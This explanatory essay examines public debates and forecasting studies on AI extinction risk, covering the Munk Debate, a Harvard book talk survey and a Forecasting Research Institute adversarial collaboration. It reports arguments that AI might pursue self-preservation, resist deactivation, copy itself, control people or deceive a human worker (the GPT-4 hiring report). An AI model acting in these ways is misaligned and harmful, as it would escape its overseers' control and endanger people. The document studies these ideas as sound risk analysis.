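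A committee member could have put Mollick's example to Yampolskiy. It is a reason to be less confident in any predicted date, including his. But those forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress, so the example gives no particular reason to think that human-level AI will arrive later than he said.

The experts differed most clearly on how concerned they were. Mollick said he was more sceptical that anyone would develop superintelligence, but that even a small chance of world destruction warranted a four or a five. He asked the committee not to let his five discourage it "from listening to the 11s". A few minutes later, Yampolskiy said he was happy to see how much they agreed, and that their average level of concern was around eight. Neither of them had given that number. The friendly exchange shows how a polite panel can obscure a large disagreement by averaging the answers.

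The committee came closest to finding a crux with its last question, which asked for two recommendations. Yampolskiy wanted Britain to ban developing unrestricted general superintelligence. He added that research could restart if people found that they could control such systems indefinitely, so he had named a discovery that would change his mind. Mollick asked for a fast-moving body to follow the newest systems, and for public investment in areas such as education. He did not say whether he thought anyone could control superintelligence, so the committee couldn't tell whether the two disagreed on the point that mattered most to Yampolskiy.

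It would have helped to follow up by asking both professors whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves, and what evidence would show it. Mollick had said that research might well fix the weaknesses of current AI, so it would also have helped to ask him whether his five would become a nine if that happened within three years. If so, he and Yampolskiy would disagree mostly about the pace of progress, and if not, about what such systems would do.

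Nobody at the session argued that the risk of extinction was negligible, so it wasn't a case of false balance in the usual sense. Mollick told the committee that he couldn't give a precise prediction on superintelligence, and that many people who study the field are very concerned. Yampolskiy, whose 99.9% estimate is at the top of the published range, therefore faced no specialist opponent. Nobody defended the companies' ability to control advanced AI, and neither witness described how widely researchers' estimates vary.

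Manin's warning about speakers who address different proposals applies here. Mollick was a useful witness on work and education but a poor match for Yampolskiy on extinction. A third witness, such as an AI researcher who believes people can control advanced systems, could have addressed Yampolskiy's condition for lifting the ban.

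## Public debates on AI extinction in Toronto and at Harvard

Unlike Yampolskiy, two researchers with similar fears faced specialist opponents, at a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The Munk Debates are a Canadian series in which the audience votes on a motion before and after the debate. The motion that night was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event sold out Roy Thomson Hall, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023).

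Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, spoke for the motion. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, spoke against it. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, so there were leading experts on both sides.

Each speaker gave a six-minute opening statement and then a short rebuttal. The four then argued freely for about 40 minutes before their closing statements. This account comes from von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thinks the danger is serious and calls himself heavily biased.

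### Two against two

The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four shortly before the debate, and The Hub (2023) published the transcripts. Bengio told him that AI smarter than people might be only a few years away. If many people could use it, he said, somebody would almost certainly misuse it or give it badly chosen instructions. It could also become dangerous without anyone intending harm. Surviving helps a system achieve almost any goal, so it might try to preserve itself and then control the people around it.

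Tegmark described three routes to extinction. An AI system could relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, or a person could tell one to kill as many people as possible. The third route, which he thought people paid too little attention to, was competition. Companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that didn't, until people were no longer in control or needed.

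LeCun compared making human-level AI safe today, before anyone has invented it, to making jet engines safe in 1930, before they existed. He expected engineers to build smarter systems gradually and to abandon any they couldn't make safe. He thought that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, and that engineers don't have to give machines the same drive.

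Mitchell said that current systems have no desires or agency of their own. She thought deliberate misuse was the only plausible danger, but doubted that AI would give anyone a powerful new way to destroy humanity, because society has so many layers of protection. She also worried that talk of extinction could deprive people of some of AI's benefits.

Von Wendt's summary of the debate shows how differently the two opponents of the motion reasoned.

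| Question | Bengio and Tegmark | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI possible in the foreseeable future? | Yes | Yes, but important elements are missing | No |
| Would it seek power? | Yes | No, because engineers will make it docile | No, because AI has no will of its own |
| Could malicious people use AI to cause an existential catastrophe? | Yes | No, because their opponents will have better AI | No, because AI won't make existing threats much worse |

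Someone who voted against the motion might have believed that superhuman AI was coming and would be safe, or that it wasn't coming at all. These beliefs imply very different policies, but the organisers counted both as votes against it.

### The count

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. When the organisers asked, 92% said they might change their minds. At the end of the video, von Wendt saw a result of 61% to 39%, which would have been a six-point fall in support.

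However, the voting system had apparently broken down in the hall, and the organisers had to ask for votes by email. They later posted a result of 64% to 36%. A reader copied this into the comments on von Wendt's post, along with the announcement that the opponents had won by a 4% gain. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* also gives 4%, but the official page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of 3%.

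Rounding can explain the last discrepancy. If support fell from 67.4% to 63.6%, the organisers would report 67% and 64%, which are three points apart. The actual fall would be 3.8 points, which rounds to four. The 61% figure may have been a partial count.

The email vote is a larger problem, because nobody has reported how many people replied. If no one had changed their mind, but 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents had answered the email, the result would still have been 64% to 36%. Von Wendt also counted the hands raised by people sitting behind the stage during one vote and found almost a tie, though they were only a small part of the audience. The official result is therefore weak evidence that the debate changed opinion at all.

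### Talking past each other

A few days later, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, analysed the debate's arguments in *Munk AI debate* (2023). He strongly supports the motion and puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years above 10%, but he found five ways the two sides had talked past each other.

LeCun and his opponents disagreed about whether to count future safety work when judging the threat. LeCun saw no existential threat because he expected people to solve the problem, while Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the threat so that they would solve it. In Byrnes's analogy, an outsider may say that fires rarely spread through cities, but the fire chief must treat this as a serious problem because preventing it is the job. Byrnes thought the disagreement over future safety work caused only a little of the confusion. According to a short commentary,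 *Munk Debate on AI*, Bengio told LeCun that anyone who proposes solutions to the safety problem must believe there is one.

The speakers also kept returning to when superhuman AI would arrive and whether large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could lead to it, though the motion mentioned neither. Byrnes points out that astronomers who saw a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123 would still call it an existential threat. He complains that Bengio came close to accepting that the danger depended on superhuman AI arriving within 20 years. Bengio had been clearer in his interview, where he said that people should start work whether superhuman AI was three years away or thirty.

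Byrnes thought that both sides mixed real arguments with remarks meant to create a favourable or unfavourable impression. He gives no example, but von Wendt reports that Mitchell repeatedly dismissed the other side's views as unscientific or as science fiction. Before the debate, Tegmark compared people who dismiss the risk to characters in *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. Remarks like these can influence listeners without giving any evidence about AI.

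All four speakers and the moderator moved between two questions, whether the threat exists and what governments should do about it. Tegmark had called for a pause in AI development, for example, and LeCun wanted developers to share their systems openly. These are separate questions, since a person can believe that alcoholism is a serious problem without wanting to ban alcohol. Byrnes himself weakly opposed a proposed ban on training very large AI systems, although he considered the risk very large.

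Mitchell also argued, in both her opening and closing statements, that discussing extinction distracts people from misinformation and bias. Byrnes replied that society can work on more than one problem, and that Mitchell's argument assumes the motion is false. If the chance of extinction is above 10%, it deserves attention even if misinformation is also serious. A commenter on his post suggested that supporting a cause raises the status of the people associated with it, which may be why other groups see it as a rival.

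The wording of the motion made these confusions more likely. Tegmark said his side was only arguing that the risk was "not zero percent", while LeCun called it negligible. Both statements can be true. LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million, according to von Wendt. Most people would call a risk that small negligible, even though it is above zero.

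Even careful listeners confused the estimates. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as giving a 10 to 50% chance of an existential catastrophe. Bengio corrected him in a comment, saying the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

*Munk Debate on AI* proposes replacing the motion with a policy claim, such as that researchers should slow down for the sake of humanity. Speakers would then have to take opposing sides on a choice, but audience members might still vote the same way for different reasons. Organisers could first hold a debate on whether AI has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years, then a separate one on whether to slow development.

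### What might change their minds

Byrnes thought that he and LeCun disagreed mainly because LeCun believed he knew roughly how to build a human-level AI that would remain obedient. Byrnes expected the same design to produce systems that pursued their own interests with no regard for people. If engineers built the design and it stayed obedient as it became more capable, Byrnes would have reason to worry less, but if it didn't, LeCun would lose the basis for much of his optimism.

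LeCun's interview gives a reason to take this crux seriously. He said that the language models of 2023 were "intrinsically unsafe" and would still be unsafe if developers scaled them up to human-level intelligence, though he didn't believe that scaling alone would get them there. He had a possible solution but hadn't built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. So he was closer to Bengio than the vote suggests, and a joint report could have listed his view of language models as a point of agreement.

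Byrnes thought four points might change Mitchell's mind. The first two were that people shouldn't be 99% sure that researchers won't reach a given goal within 30 years, and that 30 years is soon enough to plan for. The third was that a machine could understand that murder is wrong without caring, as some sociopaths do. The fourth was that a threat can be real even if nobody has a tested mathematical model of it. For example, if astronomers saw a fleet of alien spaceships approaching, people would take the possibility of extinction seriously without such a model.

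A sceptic could answer that the astronomers can see the fleet, while nobody has observed a superhuman AI. In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster similarly found the speakers' arguments largely speculative and said Tegmark hadn't credibly explained how AI would cause human extinction.

Byrnes also listed ways to change his opponents' minds, but not what would change his own. Mitchell might have chosen different questions, such as whether Tegmark could describe each step between a laboratory and human extinction. *Munk Debate on AI* is more sympathetic to LeCun. It describes his approach as testing and improving safety step by step as AI becomes more capable, and finds nothing reckless in it. It says a second opponent who also thought that advanced AI could easily be made safe would have been preferable to Mitchell, who mostly doubted that such AI would arrive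 soon.

### The predictions so far

Tegmark told Griffiths that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years or even one. The one-year and two-year dates passed in June 2024 and June 2025 without it, although he was reporting other people's forecasts and didn't give one of his own.

Bengio said that AI systems could produce quick, intuitive answers but could not think a problem through. He thought researchers might find what was missing in a few years, or might need decades. AI's gold medals at the mathematics Olympiad, which Mollick mentioned, came more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted, according to Kestin and Soares. Olympiad problems require long chains of reasoning, so the medals favour the shorter end of Bengio's range. They are also evidence against LeCun's view that something else would have to replace language models before AI could reason.

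LeCun bet that language models of the 2023 kind would disappear within five years, replaced by something more controllable. The bet runs until June 2028, and in October 2026 most leading AI systems were still language models. He considered these models unsafe, so if he loses, his reason for expecting advanced AI to be safe will be much weaker.

He also said that the best systems could hardly run for an hour without crashing, and Mitchell did not expect AI to become autonomous enough to replace all human work in the near future. AI hasn't replaced all human work, but Kestin and Soares wrote in March 2026 that AI systems were increasingly operating autonomously. Mitchell's statement that AI has no desires is harder to test, because people disagree about what would count as a desire in a machine.

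Overall, AI has advanced faster than LeCun and Mitchell suggested. This makes the motion somewhat more plausible, since AI would have to be very capable to cause extinction. But none of these results shows whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from academics and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

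About 180 people attended. They answered anonymous surveys before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares could match both surveys for 89 people. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, such as 20 to 40%, and the researchers used the middle of each range to calculate averages.

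The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but this only means that the middle person's answer moved into the next range. Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and six a lower one.

| How familiar people said they had been with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
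| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

One more person had known nothing about the arguments. Kestin and Soares report that the data for people with little familiarity are 512 times more likely if the event pushed answers upward than if answers were equally likely to move either way. That ratio comes from the nine people in this group who changed their answer. All of them moved up, and the chance of nine heads in nine coin tosses is 1 in 512. Only two self-described experts changed their answer, so their result could easily be due to chance.

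Respondents reported their familiarity with the topic only after the event. Those who found the talk persuasive might have decided they had known little beforehand, which would exaggerate the difference between newcomers and experts.

Confidence also increased, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among people with little familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But a good speaker can also make listeners more confident in a false claim, so the increase doesn't show that the audience understood the question better.

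The audience wasn't typical of the public or of AI researchers, whose estimates of extinction risk are much lower on average. People had chosen to attend an evening about a book with an alarming title. Beforehand, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. A more sceptical audience might have reacted differently.

The study also had no control group. Little else could have changed people's minds within an hour, so something about the evening probably caused the shift. It could have been the talk, Kestin's questions, the reactions of other people or, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted. Forty people completed only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning new participants to watch a recording of only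 the talk, one that also includes the conversation, or one that includes a reply from an opposing researcher.

The paper was written by Soares, who gave the talk, and Kestin, who moderated, so Soares helped to assess his own effect on the audience. Their discussion of the study's limitations covers self-selection and social pressure, but not the missing control group or their own roles. The survey was fairly simple and they published the main results in detail, which makes mistakes easier to find, but it would have been better for an independent researcher to run it.

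### Objections from a moderator

Kestin and Soares call the conversation two-sided. In one exchange, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares suggest that this serious objection may have persuaded the two experts who lowered their estimates.

A moderator who raises an objection doesn't have to defend it. If Soares replied that a model can learn what people want without caring about it, an opponent such as LeCun could have asked for evidence from current systems or described a design meant to make a model care. A moderator has other objections to get through and has to keep the conversation pleasant. Kestin had another reason not to press too hard, because Soares was his guest and became his co-author.

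Soares also gave the only opening talk, and the audience had come to question him. This may have given him the kind of advantage that partisan lawyers had over neutral ones in Lind, Thibaut and Walker's study, though nobody measured it. The organisers could have invited a researcher who disagreed with Soares, given both the same time to speak, and kept Kestin as moderator.

### What a swing can measure

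The Toronto organisers declared a winner because one side gained votes. That is a reasonable way to decide a public debate, but a poor way to judge a scientific dispute. Nobody knows the correct answer to the motion, so nobody can say whether the people who switched became more or less accurate. At Harvard, the audience's estimates moved further from the average AI researcher's. This made them more accurate if Soares is right about the danger, and less accurate if the typical researcher is right.

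The side that starts with more support has more votes to lose. If 9% of the people on each side in Toronto had switched at random, the motion would have lost about six points and gained about three, a net fall close to the one the organisers reported. The opponents could therefore have won without making a better argument than the other side.

The same calculation shows that the net figure can be misleading. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but in this example 9% did. The organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Kestin and Soares did, to find out how many people switched.

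A yes-or-no vote also misses many changes of opinion. Someone who lowers their estimate of the risk from 40% to 5% may still call AI an existential threat, and someone whose estimate stays at 1% may vote differently after hearing Tegmark say that any risk above zero is enough. The Toronto results add up to 100%, so undecided people had to pick a side or go uncounted.

An American series used a better ballot for a debate on whether to distrust the promises of AI. According to Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*, 30% supported the motion beforehand, 41% opposed it and 29% were undecided. Counting the undecided let organisers distinguish people who formed an opinion during the debate from those who abandoned one. A swing in the vote would still not measure how carefully people had listened. For example, the reporter's neighbour fell asleep before the end, having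 abstained from the first vote because she didn't know much about the subject.

People can also learn from a debate in ways a vote doesn't record. A reader who commented on von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but still moved towards Bengio because only he had said something new. That was a sensible reason to move, although the official result went in the opposite direction.

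Organisers could measure understanding by asking listeners factual questions before and after a debate. Mitchell's interview offers a good subject. News reports had claimed that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. Mitchell said that a person had suggested the hiring service and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 couldn't use the web. Organisers could ask listeners who did what and check their answers against the published record.

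The organisers could also ask whether LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, and whether he considers current language models safe. Anyone who understood his position would answer yes to the first question and no to the second. To test for false balance, they could ask people to estimate how many AI researchers put the risk near zero, as two of the four speakers in Toronto did. Neither the Toronto vote nor the Harvard survey included such a question.

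## Forecasters who disagree about AI extinction look for their cruxes

The speakers in Toronto and at Harvard had one evening to persuade an audience. Three weeks before the Toronto debate, 22 people who disagreed just as strongly about AI extinction finished eight weeks of paid work without an audience. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, had asked them to look for the cruxes of their dispute, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. Psychologists call it an adversarial collaboration when people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would settle the matter.

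The project grew out of a 2022 forecasting tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert in the tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about world affairs. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't fully taken in the arguments for worrying, while others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

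### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

The organisers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 people in the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved everyone in this group.

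The dispute was mostly between people who knew forecasting and people who knew AI. The recruitment rules also favoured people at the two ends of the range of forecasts, although the median AI researcher in surveys at the time gave 5% for a similar outcome. Equal groups with few people in the middle are useful for finding cruxes, but a juror who saw only the participants' forecasts would get a misleading picture of how expert opinion was distributed.

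The organisers asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week and paid them by the hour for up to 10. The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total, while the median member of the concerned group worked 31. Most of the discussion took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then suggested cruxes. Moderators led most of the calls and stepped in when discussions became combative. The sceptics also read essays on AI risk and could question outside experts.

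Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A future in which machines controlled billions of living people would not count, though it could count as severe disempowerment in the surveys of AI researchers.

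| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions contributed little even to the small convergence. Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had come out shortly before the project began. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

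Scientists who collaborate with their opponents report more changes in belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), about 34% of scholars who had tried it said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Few gave up their original theory, though many came to see when each side's theory applied. These scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, while the forecasters had only arguments, existing evidence and each other's predictions.

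### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap: the groups had not engaged properly or understood each other, they expected different developments by 2030, they expected different developments in the longer run, or they disagreed about something deeper than AI.

At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, to check how well the groups understood each other. The sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong before 2100, that killing everybody is hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group gave much the same account of the sceptics' case. The sceptics could also explain the concerned group's case, which was that AI is progressing rapidly, that there is no known way to make it pursue human aims, and that companies have incentives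 to be careless. The speakers in Toronto had often failed to address each other's arguments on similar points.

The long hours and the funder's part in choosing the concerned group also make it harder to blame weak participants. But Rosenberg and colleagues themselves judged how well the summaries matched, and a person can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Three members of the concerned group were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them. The report describes its evidence against this explanation as "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another, and "moderate" seems more accurate.

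### How to score a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and developed four questions that people spent about an hour on. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

In an example from the report, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if it can, she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her estimate if it can't follows from these numbers, because her two possible future estimates must average out to her present one:

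(20% − 35% × 28%) ÷ 65% = 15.7%

A good crux for Alice is one that she expects to move her a long way. The organisers measured movement on a logarithmic scale, since they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If her estimate changes from *p* to *q*, the size of the move is

move = *q* × log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

with logarithms to base 10. The move is zero if *q* equals *p*. The question's value of information is the average of the two possible moves, weighted by Alice's chance *c* of a yes:

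value of information = *c* × (move if yes) + (1 − *c*) × (move if no)

These formulas reproduce the report's published figures. Alice's move would be 0.00797 after a yes and 0.00266 after a no, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266, or about 0.0045. An oracle that could tell her today whether AI would cause a catastrophe would have a value of 0.217. The question therefore has about 2% of the value of a perfect answer, which would have put it among the better questions for the concerned group.

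A question can also score zero. In the project's published data and code, the Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, a sceptic who thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. She put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not such an attack happened.

A separate score, the value of discrimination, measures how much a question would bring two people together. If their estimates are *a* and *b*, the gap between them is

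gap = (*a* − *b*) × (log of *a*'s odds − log of *b*'s odds)

where the odds of *a* are *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). The score is today's gap minus the gap they can expect after the answer:

value of discrimination = gap now − [*c* × (gap if yes) + (1 − *c*) × (gap if no)]

Two people may disagree about how likely a yes is, so *c* here combines their estimates. The organisers multiplied the two people's odds of a yes, took the square root and converted the result back into a probability. A negative score means the answer would probably widen the pair's disagreement.

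### The best question by 2030

The strongest question for bringing people together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI could work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance at 15%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 31.5% (both names are pseudonyms). Combining their odds gives about 22%.

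| Situation | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Difference in points | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| METR doesn't find them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected gap afterwards is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, roughly 5% smaller than the present gap. In ordinary percentage points, the difference would shrink from 22.7 to about 21.7. This was the median result among the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned forecaster.

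Blake and Yael would get closer only if METR did not find the abilities, because then Yael would worry less. If METR did find them, Yael would worry more, Blake's view would barely change, and the gap would grow. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but saw only a 1% chance that METR would find the abilities.

The same question accounted for more of the disagreement between some pairs. Riley, in the concerned group, thought METR would probably find the abilities, while a sceptic called Flint was almost sure it wouldn't. If Flint were right, Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to about 24%. The question therefore accounted for 23% of the gap between them. An organiser who wants a productive exchange could ask possible witnesses for such estimates beforehand and look for a pair like this.

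Many popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if the American economy grew by 4% a year, if the government required tests before companies released AI systems, or if AI became a partisan issue. These topics are unlikely to explain why two witnesses disagree about extinction, though a jury could have other good reasons to discuss them.

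One question would probably have widened the gap between the groups. It asked whether at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims people intend, would have halved their own estimates of the risk by 2030. Riley's estimate would drop to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't, which Riley thought more likely. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would ignore the result.

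The effects are small partly because a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of moving to 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The organisers also asked about each event separately, and several alarming developments together might change more minds than any one of them. With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings could be due to chance. These participants found no decisive near-term question, but one may exist, and other people might find better questions.

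### The same machines on a different timetable

The groups agreed more about the distant future than their estimates for 2100 suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median member of the concerned group gave 88%. Their estimates of the chance of serious harm over a thousand years were also fairly close.

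| When AI causes at least one severe harm | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Medians for separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole.)

The harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a drop in average well-being below 4 out of 10, so the groups could give similar totals while disagreeing about extinction. The concerned group's median probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%. The concerned group also put the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%, so the dispute wasn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

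Much of the disagreement was about how quickly AI would advance and spread. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people long after AI had mastered most others. They thought robots would improve slowly and businesses would take a long time to adopt new technology. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

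A jury that asked only about 2100 could easily miss this. A witness who says 0.1% might seem to think AI is harmless, but could still expect serious trouble in 2300. But nobody has shown that people can forecast that far ahead. Most research on forecasting skill covers periods of up to two years, and many participants stressed how uncertain they were. The thousand-year figures are useful for understanding what the groups believe, but are weak evidence about what will happen.

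### Two starting points

Some of the disagreement had little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, including the many large mammals that died out. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would kill everyone, and the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that people would remain safe beside something much cleverer than themselves.

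Teshi, in the concerned group, said the two sides reach different numbers because sceptics tend to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried people list everything that must go right for it to survive. In an invented example, if extinction requires four failures and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. If survival requires four successes and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 41%, so the risk is 59%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of list, even though each step sounds reasonable.

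Judging by the scores, the groups also seem to have trusted different people. Of the questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for the sceptics was whether the median superforecaster would put the extinction risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether the alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Participants may have thought that people whose judgment they trusted would change their minds only for a good reason, and probably didn't mean that they would simply copy their colleagues.

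This explanation fits the lack of movement, but the evidence for it is less systematic. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed these patterns in the participants' comments but say a detailed analysis was beyond the project's scope. The two camps were also less uniform than their labels suggest, and both were split over what rapid economic growth would mean for the risk. When the organisers asked about a year of world growth above 15% before 2070, ten participants said it would raise their estimate of the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that AI had become dangerously capable.

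### The forecasts after three years

Most of the questions have a 2030 deadline, so it is too early to say which group was right. AI systems won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, ten years earlier than superforecasters had expected in the tournament from which the sceptics came, and five years earlier than its experts had expected. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found that both the superforecasters and the experts had greatly underestimated near-term progress, and that the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% chance to benchmark results that occurred. This is a secondary account, and it covers the whole tournament, not the 22 people who took part in the 2023 project.

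Although faster progress weakens the sceptics' case that dangerous AI is a long way off, their answers suggest that it would barely change their estimates of extinction risk. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and 0.10% if it didn't. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of doing this, while the concerned group gave it 10%. Someone can therefore be wrong about how quickly AI will improve and still see no reason to change their mind about extinction.

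The METR question is more relevant, but its conditions are strict. An evaluator has to conclude that AI has all three abilities, so a report from METR or the UK AI Security Institute that a system had escaped from a test environment would not be enough by itself. The wording is also ambiguous. Avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies or breaking into a secure computing centre, which is much harder. One sceptic, James, objected that a system might have the abilities only in a very weak form, and that the discovery would probably prompt people to improve their safeguards.

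AI researchers as a whole have since become somewhat more worried, though this finding comes from surveys of different people, who answered a different question. The project's medians summarise the views of 22 people in the spring of 2023. An organiser who quotes these medians to a jury should give that date and ask the witnesses for their current estimates.

### What an afternoon of testimony can uncover

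Based on the median hours, the participants spent roughly 1,200 hours in total. A jury that hears two witnesses for an afternoon is very unlikely to find a better test than they did. In the lake example, Ortiz and Lind disagreed about something a laboratory could measure within a week. The organisers of a jury on AI extinction risk shouldn't promise jurors a similarly quick test.

In an afternoon, jurors can find out what each witness means by catastrophe, when they expect powerful AI, and whether they think it will develop dangerous aims. Jurors could also ask each witness to summarise the other's case before criticising it, as participants did in the calls. If the other witness accepts the summary, jurors can be more confident that the dispute isn't a simple misunderstanding.

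The organisers could save time by borrowing the METR question and asking each witness how likely the finding is, and how high they would put the risk with and without it. The witnesses should get the question in advance, because quick answers can be unreliable. When the concerned group spent about ten minutes on whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate of the overall risk if this happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their original estimate.

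People are also poor judges of what would change their minds. Members of the concerned group often said new policies would make little difference to their estimates, but some then lowered their estimates substantially because policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk. Asking a witness "What would change your mind?" is therefore a useful start, but jurors should also ask what has changed the witness's mind before.

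None of this would make the witnesses agree, but a jury may not need them to. Citizens usually have to recommend a policy, and people with very different estimates can support the same one. A sceptic called Gus wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another argued that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance. If both witnesses would support the same safety tests, jurors can recommend those tests without deciding whose estimate is right.

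Understanding the two starting points may also help jurors more than another technical detail would. They don't need to know how AI works to ask whether a long theoretical argument should outweigh the historical record, or whether that record is relevant to something so new. Hearing both views could help them notice which one they already favour.

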